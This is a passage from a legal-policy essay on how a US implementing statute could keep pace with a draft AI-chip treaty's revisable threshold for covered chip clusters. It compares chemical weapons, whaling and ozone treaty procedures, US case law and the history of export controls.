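# Keeping domestic law in step with a treaty's changing definition of covered AI chips

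## What a chip treaty has to define, and how a treaty becomes domestic law

AI chips are processors for the heavy arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. A handful of firms make nearly all of them, and the largest AI systems need thousands at a time, so people who want governments to limit AI development often propose a treaty on chips. Such a treaty would have to define its covered hardware, meaning the chips and groups of chips to which its duties apply. The definition would almost certainly contain a number, which would need revising as chips and algorithms improved. As of October 2026 no treaty of this kind is in force. But governments have found with treaties on chemical weapons, whaling and the ozone layer that a change states agree among themselves does not necessarily change the law a company has to obey.

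Suppose a treaty obliges states to put under international monitoring every set of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. A company that keeps two servers in one building, each with eight H100s, has exactly sixteen, so the rules do not cover it. Then the treaty body, an organ that the treaty set up and that can revise its technical numbers, lowers the limit to eight. The company now has twice the new limit, though its hardware has not changed. The treaty alone rarely settles whether the company must now declare its servers, or whether it can be prosecuted if it does not. Before the new figure can bind the company, a rule in domestic law has to contain it or refer to it.

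### The draft treaty's definitions

Both figures in the example come from *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft sets the threshold at sixteen, and the annotations mention that it might have to fall to eight. Under the draft, states would ban large training runs and open their chip clusters to a new International Superintelligence Agency.

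The definitions stand in *Article II*, and they start from a score for a single chip. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a measure of speed that the United States government already uses in its export rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes up most of the work in training a model. The factor 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula includes it because a chip usually runs faster on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would overstate its performance. The draft also specifies "non-sparse" operations, which excludes the speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.

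An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, and the draft's authors take that amount of computing capacity as their unit, the H100-equivalent. A covered chip cluster is then a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total, which comes to 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. (The figure 15,840 appears in the article a second time, as the trillions of operations per second that sixteen H100s perform together. The match is an accident of having sixteen chips and 16-bit numbers. A legislator who copied the figure with the wrong unit would set the limit at one chip.)

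Chips form a networked cluster if they sit in the same place, if the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. The draft uses 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers. It sets the chip threshold at sixteen H100s partly because sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and partly because smaller clusters would be harder to find. The number also fits the draft's limits on training. Under the draft's optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a developer's government must report a training run, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which the ban begins. If the treaty body tightened the training limits, it would have reason to lower the chip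 threshold too.

One of the paper's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-way H100 servers in the same building. A company with two such servers would have exactly 16 H100s and fall outside the definition, which requires more than 16. Article V of the paper's draft treaty lets chips outside a covered cluster stay unmonitored, but describes them as having a capacity of less than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of exactly 16 fits neither description. Negotiators could easily fix this, but if Congress copied both the definition and Article V into a statute, the company would not know whether its chips could stay unmonitored, even before anyone lowered the threshold.

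The term "AI chip" itself has a larger gap. The authors define AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations, add that the term may include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose, and note in brackets that an annex would need to define it more precisely. Nobody has written that annex. The authors concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and say they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. But their definition of a covered chip cluster still begins with a set of AI chips, so somebody has to decide which chips to count before adding up the capacity. A room full of powerful gaming graphics cards is the obvious hard case, and officials would have to answer this kind of question again with each generation of hardware.

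The drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that many of their numbers are best guesses. They expect that such details would probably sit outside a real treaty's main text, and included the numbers only to make the draft more concrete. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), kept the same chip definitions but gave control to a council that would start with only the United States and China. The four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, acknowledged that no government would implement the agreement "tomorrow". When they published the paper in conference proceedings the following July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), they still wrote that the political will did not exist. The draft is useful here because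 it contains specific words and numbers that a legislature would have to deal with, whether or not the drafters are right about superintelligence.

### Treaty, annex, statute, regulation

A chip treaty reaches companies through four layers of law. The treaty's main text contains the promises that states make to one another, and changing it usually requires the states to ratify an amendment. The annex contains the lists and numbers, and states often agree to an easier procedure for revising it. Both bind states. An implementing statute turns a state's promises into duties for people and companies under domestic law. A government agency then uses powers the statute gives it to issue regulations on matters such as deadlines, forms and detailed lists.

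The chemical weapons regime has all four. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention's Annex on Chemicals lists substances for special control. In 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which made it a federal crime to use or possess a chemical weapon, and the Department of Commerce issued regulations for American businesses. The draft cites this legislation as its precedent for restricting private industry under a treaty.

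The draft chip treaty's articles, like the convention's, are addressed to states. "Each Party shall ensure" that covered chip clusters are in declared facilities, and each party must send the agency a register of its clusters and give 14 days' notice before a transfer of AI chips. So when the treaty body lowers the threshold, it changes what the United States owes the other parties, while the company's legal position depends on the two domestic layers.

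### Why the United States would need a statute

Article VI of the US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but courts can directly enforce only some treaty provisions. A self-executing provision has the force of domestic law as soon as the United States ratifies the treaty. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States toward other countries, but Congress must generally legislate before courts can enforce it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that the Supreme Court has treated a provision as non-self-executing where the text shows that intention, or where the Senate made it a condition of its consent. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, from the American Society of International Law, courts have been reluctant to find provisions self-executing.

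The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008, text on FindLaw). The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, had ruled that the United States failed to inform 51 named Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that it owed them a review of their convictions. One of them, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas and asked the state's courts to apply the ruling, as a memorandum from the President had directed state courts to do. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally but held that it was not domestic law. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. The President's memorandum could not make the ruling domestic law either,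 because turning a non-self-executing obligation into domestic law is up to Congress.

A vote to lower a chip threshold is not a court judgment, and a treaty could be more explicit than the Charter about the effect of such votes. But the draft's "Each Party shall ensure" closely resembles the Charter's language because it commits a government to act later. If the Senate approved it in that form, an American court would very probably call it non-self-executing, and the Commerce Department could not enforce the new threshold on the strength of the treaty body's vote alone.

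The case for a statute is even stronger for criminal penalties. In *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, Dodge (2013) states the general American rule that a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime. He traces the rule to 1793, when the government prosecuted a man named Henfield for violating American treaties, with no statute to support the charge. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act the next year. Supreme Court decisions in 1812 and 1816 then ended prosecutions for crimes that no statute had created, and lawyers have generally taken those decisions to cover treaty crimes too.

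The rule is less settled than that history suggests. In a comment under Dodge's post, the lawyer Marty Lederman objected that neither decision, nor any other from the Supreme Court, establishes it, and Mulligan attributes the point only to lower courts. Lederman seems to be right about the precedents. Still, a government that relied on the doubt would risk its first prosecution of a chip owner on a question that Congress could settle with a short statute. Funding is another reason for a statute, since lower courts have also held that a treaty cannot by itself spend federal funds. A chip treaty would need money for inspectors and, as the draft anticipates, possibly for compensating owners if the government took their chips.

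If an agreement requires legislation and Congress passes none, the United States may still be in default toward the other parties, even though its companies break no law at home. Some countries don't have this gap because, as Dodge notes, they give treaties direct effect even in criminal law.

Once Congress passes a statute to implement a treaty, the statute's words govern, and American courts may read them more narrowly than the treaty's. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the chemical weapons act to charge a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox, car door and doorknob of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn. The Supreme Court noted that the convention was not self-executing and created obligations only for nations, and it declined to decide how far the convention reached. It held that the act, despite its very broad definition of a chemical weapon,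 did not cover this local assault, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to take over such crimes from the states. A chip owner's obligations would likewise depend on how American courts read the statute, which might not cover everything in the treaty's annex.

### An annex change that reached private people

Something close to the Monday-and-Tuesday case has already happened to whale hunters in Alaska. *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the events. Governments could amend earlier whaling treaties only by formal protocol, which was too slow for seasonal quotas. In 1946 they created an International Whaling Commission that could change a Schedule of regulations, in effect an annex, by a three-fourths vote. The Schedule protected the endangered bowhead whale but exempted native subsistence hunting. In 1977 the Commission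 deleted the exemption by 17 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. A government could exempt itself from the change by objecting within 90 days. The United States prepared an environmental study and considered objecting, but did not.

The vote did not bind the hunters by itself. Congress had passed a Whaling Convention Act in 1949, which empowered the Secretary of State to accept or object to Schedule amendments and the Secretary of Commerce to adopt the domestic regulations needed to carry out the Commission's rules. The Commerce Department did so, and the hunters sued. They argued that the convention covered commercial vessels, not their small boats, so the Commission had exceeded its powers and the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. The trial judge thought the case was too entangled with foreign policy for a court to decide. The Ninth Circuit disagreed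 and sent the case back. It reasoned that courts routinely decide whether an agency has exceeded its statute, and that a treaty bears on that question only as far as Congress has made it relevant. A company that became subject to regulation because a chip threshold was lowered could try the same argument.

### Three ways to draft the definition

Congress would therefore have to legislate and choose how the statute identifies the covered hardware. It need not spell out every term itself. In *United States v. Smith* (1820), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal statute that punished piracy "as defined by the law of nations".

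With a fixed definition, Congress writes the figure, say 253,440 TPP, into the statute, and the company isn't covered until Congress passes another statute. With a reference to the treaty annex as amended, the statute applies to whatever hardware the annex covers at the time, so the company is covered as soon as the treaty body's change takes effect. With an update by rule, the statute allows or requires an official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, to revise the domestic list when the treaty's list changes, and the company's duties change when the official acts.

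Only the fixed definition leaves Congress in control of the number. The other two raise a problem under the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not give its legislative power to others. How serious the problem is depends a good deal on who changes the number and under what instructions.

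## Step one: find out what the treaty body can change

Whoever drafts the implementing statute has to start with how the treaty can be changed. The treaty body could lower the threshold for covered chips through several kinds of legal act. Some bind the United States only if it ratifies them, some bind it unless it objects in time, some bind it even if it voted against them, and some create no duty at all. A statute that carried over everything the treaty body adopted would turn recommendations into law for American companies, while one that waited for ratified amendments would miss most changes to a technical list.

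Amendments need ratification, which in the United States usually requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Ratification is slow and sometimes never happens. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The whaling commission's votes, by contrast, needed no ratification and bound every government that did not object in time. Under the ozone treaties, some votes, called adjustments, bind even the governments that voted against them. Treaty bodies also adopt decisions, recommendations and guidelines, which are often not binding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting countries, works entirely through nonbinding guidelines.

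### The chemical schedules, day by day

The chip treaty takes its three organs from the chemical weapons regime: a conference of all the parties, a smaller executive council, and a technical secretariat under a director-general. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change that convention.

Amending the treaty is difficult. Any party may propose an amendment, but the parties consider it only if at least a third of them declare their support within 30 days of its circulation. A special conference then meets, at least 60 days after circulation. The amendment passes if a majority of all parties (at least 97 of 193) vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it, so one slow legislature can delay it for years. It binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after the last of those states ratifies.

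The easier route is available for annex changes "of an administrative or technical nature" and for every change to the Annex on Chemicals, even one with large financial or political consequences. It cannot be used to change the parts of two other annexes that deal with confidentiality and with challenge inspections, which one state demands of another.

When a government proposes adding a chemical to the list, the Director-General promptly sends the proposal to all parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against it, which seem to run from receipt of the proposal and so overlap with the Director-General's 60. If the Council recommends adoption, the parties have another 90 days to object, and if none does, the proposal is approved. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties of the approval,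 unless the Council has recommended, or the Conference has decided on, another date. With that default delay, the whole procedure takes about 360 days if everyone uses all the time available, and 270 if the Council answers on the first day.

If the Council instead recommends rejecting a proposal, the proposal fails unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects to a recommendation of either kind, the matter goes to the next session of the Conference, where every party has a seat, and the Conference decides it "as a matter of substance".

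Under the whaling convention, an objection freed the objecting government from the change. Here, an objection to a new chemical only moves the decision from the Council to the Conference, and if the Conference approves the chemical, the change binds the objector too. The parties followed this article when they added new nerve agents to the list in 2019. An American drafter should therefore assume that the United States can delay a change to the chemical list and argue against it, but can't refuse it without leaving the convention.

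A year may be too long to wait for a change to a chip threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They infer that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. On that trend, a limit of sixteen H100s should fall to eight in less than eight months, to about five after one year, and to under two after two years. A change to eight made through the chemical procedure could come about four months late, even if the procedure started on the first day. Scher and colleagues' proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the trend. But they warn that progress can also jump, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven.

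### One ozone meeting, three kinds of result

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure with a narrower scope. Paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, in the current text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), allows the parties to adjust the production and consumption limits for substances the protocol already controls, and the scores for how much damage each substance does. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries the protocol treats separately and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds all parties, with no right to object, and by default takes effect six months after the official notice.

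To add a substance, however, the parties have to follow the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, under paragraph 10 (the convention's text is in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). By default, an amendment to a protocol enters into force only once two-thirds of the protocol's parties have ratified it. A state that ratifies later is bound from the ninetieth day after it deposits its ratification, and a state that never ratifies is not bound by the amendment.

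At their meeting in Montreal in September 1997, the parties adopted both kinds of change. According to the notice that the United Nations sent to governments afterwards, they adopted three sets of adjustments, which would take effect in six months without ratification, and an amendment that needed twenty ratifications. In UNEP's *Decision IX/10*, which was not binding, they also noted that many parties had yet to ratify the amendments agreed in London and Copenhagen, by then seven and five years old, and urged them to do so. The decision is good evidence of how unevenly parties ratify amendments.

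The parties numbered the adjustments as decisions too, IX/1 to IX/3, so the word "decision" covered both binding limits and a nonbinding request adopted at the same three-day meeting. A statute that required American companies to comply with "decisions of the Meeting of the Parties" would leave them to work out which decisions were binding. The reliable test is the treaty article under which the parties acted. Some decisions still fall in between, such as those on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, which a federal appeals court declined to enforce in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

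If negotiators of a chip treaty copied the protocol's split between limits and substances, the parties could lower the limit from sixteen H100s to eight by vote, but they would need an amendment to cover a new kind of chip. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the opposite, allowing new entries to its list by the easier route. A chip treaty may well need to add new kinds of chips more often than it needs to change the limit, because nobody has yet drawn the line between AI chips and other chips.

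The parties could not use the easy procedure to adjust the protocol's global warming scores until they amended paragraph 9 in Kigali in 2016 (text from the Government of Canada). An earlier amendment (text from UNEP) changed the voting rule, which had originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The equivalent for chips would be a majority that represented half of the world's AI computing capacity, and the governments with the largest data centers would probably ask for it.

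Adjustments also take time. The parties voted in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the main changes took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Two of those nearly eight months passed before the notice was issued. The parties don't vote on adjustments every year, either. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the earliest being the second and the latest the thirtieth.

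### Who can lower the threshold in the draft treaty

The draft chip treaty has a much faster procedure. Under Article III, the Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and the Executive Council decides on them. The Director-General may also act alone and immediately to change the training limits, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Neither the chemical nor the ozone procedure lets one official bind the parties in this way.

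If the Director-General lowers the limit from sixteen to eight, the company with two eight-H100 servers has a covered cluster that same day, and its government must immediately ensure that the servers are in a declared facility. But moving chips requires 14 days' notice to the agency, unless the move counts as an emergency, so almost half of the thirty days would pass before the servers could be moved. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters when it takes effect, but no such period after a threshold changes. It also leaves open whether the Director-General may repeat a change that has lapsed, or use the emergency power to raise a limit, though it is hard to see how leaving a strict limit in place could pose a security risk.

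The power also has a drafting gap. It extends to "the size of covered compute clusters (Article V)", but Article V takes its definition from Article II, which also contains the figure of sixteen. The power does not extend to the definition of an AI chip, which the Director-General could change only through an ordinary proposal to the Council.

The Council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. They first seek consensus. If they have not reached it after 24 hours, they vote, and the change stands if a majority of the members "present and voting" accept it. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members. If ten attend and all of them vote, six can approve the change. Those six would be 40% of the Council, and a very small share of the treaty's parties if most of the world's states joined.

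The number could be smaller still, because the drafters did not define "present and voting". Under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the phrase covers only members that vote for or against. If the Council adopted that meaning, abstentions would not count. With ten members present and seven abstaining, two votes against one would be enough, and with nine abstaining, a single vote would be enough. The drafters evidently did not intend this, since their commentary describes approval by "a simple majority of Executive Council members", which would be eight. If a new threshold passed with seven votes, which would be enough if six were required but not if eight were, a company prosecuted under it could argue that the threshold had never validly changed.

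The permanent members have no veto. If all fifteen members vote, the ten elected states can outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together, and no state can exempt itself from the result. So for the American government, a Council vote on the threshold would resemble an ozone adjustment, except that most parties would have no vote.

A majority can also loosen the limits. The drafters say they made amendments hard to pass to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. But under Article XIV a change to "specific definitions" isn't an amendment, so the same Council majority that lowered the limit to eight could later raise it to a hundred. The agency's tests of newly trained models are supposed to inform such changes, but the draft doesn't require the Council to follow the results.

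Two other provisions overlap with these. The Conference of all the parties is to "adopt and revise Annexes" on the Council's recommendation. If negotiators moved the numbers into an annex without rewriting Article III, it would be unclear whether the Conference or the Council had final authority over the threshold. For true amendments, the drafters adopted the chemical convention's rule that silence counts as approval. If the Council recommends an amendment, it is approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The chemical convention limits this rule to technical changes, but here it could apply to changes to the main text. The Senate would then have 90 days to deliberate before the United States had to reject the amendment or accept it by default.

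### The version with a council of two

Scher and colleagues' agreement of November 2025 keeps the Director-General's power to make emergency changes for thirty days. But its Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can act on its own initiative only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions. An emergency change therefore lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

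The text is less clear about ordinary changes. One article lets the technical body "propose" new definitions, while another lets it change them subject to the Council's veto. If the second wording governs, an ordinary change stands until someone vetoes it, and there is no deadline for a veto. An American company could then be subject to a new threshold that its government never voted on. An emergency change, by contrast, fails if the two governments do nothing.

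An amendment to this agreement takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it, so the United States can refuse a change but parties outside the Council can't. Those parties may send in recommendations, and if they dislike the outcome, they can only withdraw, on 12 months' notice. If Britain or Japan joined without a seat on the Council, it would need an implementing statute that could handle changes its government had never accepted, to the main text as well as to a list.

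Scher and colleagues left the treaty text out of the version they published in 2026 and pointed readers to the longer paper for it. There they still describe the Council of two and note that the thresholds can change once the agreement is in force. They argue that an agreement stays most flexible if few parties have to consent to a change. That is probably right about speed, but the quickest of these procedures also gives the least say to the states that would have to enforce the result.

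The table sets out the rules that a drafter would have to sort before writing a word of the statute.

| Type of change | Who decides | Can a state refuse? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, Chemical Weapons Convention | A majority of all parties with no vote against; every state that voted yes must ratify | Yes: one vote against stops it for everyone | 30 days after the last required ratification |
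| Amendment, Montreal Protocol | The parties adopt it, and each ratifies for itself | Yes, by not ratifying | When enough parties have ratified (two-thirds by default), and only for those that ratify |
| Change to the whaling Schedule | Three-fourths of the commission's votes | Yes, by objecting within 90 days | After the time for objections |
| Change to the chemical list, Chemical Weapons Convention | The Council recommends and silence approves; after an objection, the Conference decides | No, an objection only moves the decision to the Conference | 180 days after notice of approval, by default |
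| Adjustment, Montreal Protocol | The parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with majorities in both groups of countries | No | Six months after the official notice, by default |
| Decision that only notes or urges | The meeting of the parties | There is no duty to refuse | It has no binding effect |
| Emergency change, draft chip treaty | The Director-General | No | At once, for 30 days unless the Council approves it |
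| Ordinary threshold change, draft chip treaty | The Council, by a majority of members present and voting | No | No date in the draft |
| Amendment, draft chip treaty | All parties, if necessary by 90 days' silence after a Council recommendation | Yes: one rejection stops it for everyone | No separate date in the draft |
| Emergency change, Scher and colleagues | The Director-General, then the Council | Only Council members, at first the United States and China | At once, for 30 days unless the Council approves it |
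| Ordinary threshold change, Scher and colleagues | The technical body, subject to veto | Only Council members | No date in the text |
| Amendment, Scher and colleagues | The Council, by consensus | Only Council members | As soon as the Council agrees |

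## Fixing the definition in the statute

Congress can avoid most of the trouble with treaty procedures by keeping their results from changing domestic law automatically. It can write a fixed definition of covered hardware into the implementing statute, or it can use a dated reference, which points to the treaty as it stood on a stated day. In both cases, a later vote by the treaty body changes the United States' obligations to other governments, but a company's duties stay the same until Congress passes another statute.

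The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act was passed as part of an omnibus spending act of 21 October 1998. Congress copied the convention's three schedules of chemicals, from sarin and ricin to phosgene, into the Act's definitions, which are now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. The parties to the convention added new nerve agents to the schedules in 2019, but in November 2025 the Code still printed the 1998 list. The entry for mustard gas also has a stray parenthesis, which the Code's editors could only point out in a footnote.

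The same spending act added a dated treaty reference to the Clean Air Act for methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set a phase-out date of 2001. In September 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on 2005 for industrialized countries, and Congress responded with section 7671c(h) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It forbids the EPA to end production before 2005 and requires a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than," the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Congress needed the date because the Clean Air Act otherwise defines the Protocol to include later adjustments.

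The clause sets both a minimum and a maximum. If the parties had later moved the phase-out forward to 2003, the EPA could not have adopted the new date, and the United States would have broken the treaty unless Congress acted in time. The parties never did so. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit described a treaty ban that still began after the end of 2004.

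The words "in effect" also need care, because by default an adjustment binds the parties only six months after the official notice. If Congress had chosen a date in January 1998, the clause would have locked in the schedule that the parties had just voted to replace.

### What Congress gains

A company can read a fixed definition and know what the law covers, which is especially valuable if a violation can lead to prison. Methyl bromide producers had this certainty. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1999) cut their allowances by 25 percent and announced the remaining steps: 50 percent in 2001, 70 percent in 2003 and a full phase-out in 2005. The agency received four comments on the proposal, and none disputed the 25 percent. Congress had left little to argue about, but the cut was also cheap. Consumption was already 10 to 15 percent below the baseline, and the EPA estimated the extra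 cost at under $2 million a year.

With a fixed definition, the government also doesn't have to defend the choice of numbers under the nondelegation doctrine, because Congress chose them itself. A reference to the treaty as it stood on a set date gives the same protection, since Congress could read that text before adopting it. Members may not consider the definition closely when they vote, however. The chemical definitions begin on page 856 of the 1998 spending act as printed, and few members probably voted for or against the act because of them.

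Freezing the number also guards against a treaty body that becomes too lenient. If the body raised the limit from sixteen H100s to a hundred, American companies would still be held to sixteen, but they would face tighter rules than their foreign competitors. Congress ruled out that outcome for methyl bromide with the words "not more stringent than". A chip statute that copied the clause would need to make clear whether officials could ever set stricter rules than the treaty's.

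### A fixed table that went out of date

Fixed numbers in a statute provide less certainty when other rules overtake them. In 1990 Congress added a table to the Clean Air Act that set annual limits on the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. For most of them, a producer could make 85 percent of its baseline in 1991 and 15 percent from 1997 through 1999. Production had to stop in 2000, or in 2002 for the solvent methyl chloroform. The treaty schedule moved faster. EPA says its regulations ended production of halons, which are used to fight fires, at the start of 1994, and of nearly all the other chemicals in the same class except methyl bromide at the start of 1996.

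The table is still in the Code. In its 2006 opinion, the D.C. Circuit cited the statute when it remarked that most of these chemicals "were phased out in 2000". The remark did not affect the result, but a company's lawyers could make the same mistake of treating an outdated number as current.

New legislation is also slow. Congress added the methyl bromide clause thirteen months after the parties voted, and the EPA's first rule under it took effect on 1 July 1999, six months after the first cut was due. The process took about 21 months from the vote to the rule taking effect. If a chip threshold had to fall by a factor of three each year, a limit of sixteen H100s would need to drop to just over two in that time.

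### Export thresholds since 2022

Chip makers responded quickly to the numerical limits in the Commerce Department's export rules. In October 2022 the department began requiring a license to send an AI chip to China if the chip had both a speed score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a connection of exactly 600. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was just as fast but had a connection of 400. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower connection and a speed score more than three times the limit.

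A year later, in October 2023, the department dropped the connection test. A chip now fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters). The density test stops a maker from avoiding the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which helps in running trained models, and in April 2025 the department told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license.

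Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule covered it too. Nvidia brought out a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707.

In a January 2025 rule, the department kept the limits for single chips but extended the license requirement to most of the world. It also capped many countries' total imports through 2027 at 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

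The latest change, in January 2026, loosened the controls. Officials had presumed they would refuse applications to send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but they now review these applications case by case. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the conditions listed in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's performance, and the total TPP of a product sent to China must stay below half of what American customers receive, a limit that adjusts as sales grow.

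A day after the rule came out, the President imposed a 25 percent tariff on some imported chips, defined by two narrow bands. One covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, but only the H200 falls within this band, because its memory is faster. Scher and colleagues count capacity by TPP alone because they consider memory less important than speed. American officials evidently thought memory mattered enough to include in the definition. If they were right, a statute with a fixed formula could not add memory without being amended.

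If Congress had written the October 2022 test into a statute, Nvidia could have kept selling the A800 and H800 until Congress amended the law. The Commerce Department took a year to restrict those chips, even though it could act without Congress. The draft treaty's definition is harder to design around because it adds up the capacity of every chip in a cluster. A company with 108 H20s would exceed the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, if the H20 counted as an AI chip. Owners would be more likely to avoid the limit by dividing their chips among several buildings.

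The history also offers an argument for putting a fixed number in the statute, because only a statute could have stopped the Commerce Department from relaxing its own rules in 2026. Several members of Congress wanted such a statute. But even the AI Overwatch Act, a bill introduced in December 2025 that would let Congress review exports to China, contains no threshold of its own, according to Mayer Brown. It relies on the department's classification numbers and adds "functional equivalents".

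### How fast a limit of sixteen ages

Export limits change partly for trade and diplomatic reasons, but a treaty limit would also have to change because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents has to fall to 16 ÷ rᵗ after t years to catch the same models. With the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years. If Congress left the limit at sixteen, an unmonitored company could do after one year what took 48 H100s when the law passed, and after two years what took 144.

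The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the required computation halves about every eight months. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from five months to fourteen, or yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a yearly factor of about four in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

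Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect a slower fall at small scale. Their experiments on individual innovations, combined with other research, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. They traced most of the difference to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. Training runs that fit on sixteen H100s are small by industry standards, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth for this limit.

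| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until one H100 reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 10.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 years |
| 1.8× | 8.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 years |
| 3× | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 4× | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| 5.3× | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 years |

Congress could write a falling limit into the statute, as it did for ozone-depleting chemicals. That would raise no delegation problem, but the range in the table shows how wrong the limit could be. Suppose the statute lowered the limit to two H100s after two years. If progress were slow, officials would be inspecting small workshops when a limit of seven would be enough. If it were fast, they would be missing clusters that mattered. The ozone schedule could work because it told producers how fast to cut. A chip schedule would have to predict how fast researchers will improve their algorithms,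 and a single invention can make that prediction wrong.

Few individuals can afford sixteen H100s today, but as computing capacity gets cheaper, the same limit will affect university departments and hobbyists. They will ask Congress to raise it just when better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

### Defining the hardware by purpose

A fixed definition doesn't need a number or a list. The criminal part of the U.S. chemical weapons law (*18 U.S.C. § 229F*) covers any toxic chemical "except where intended for a purpose not prohibited". The exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

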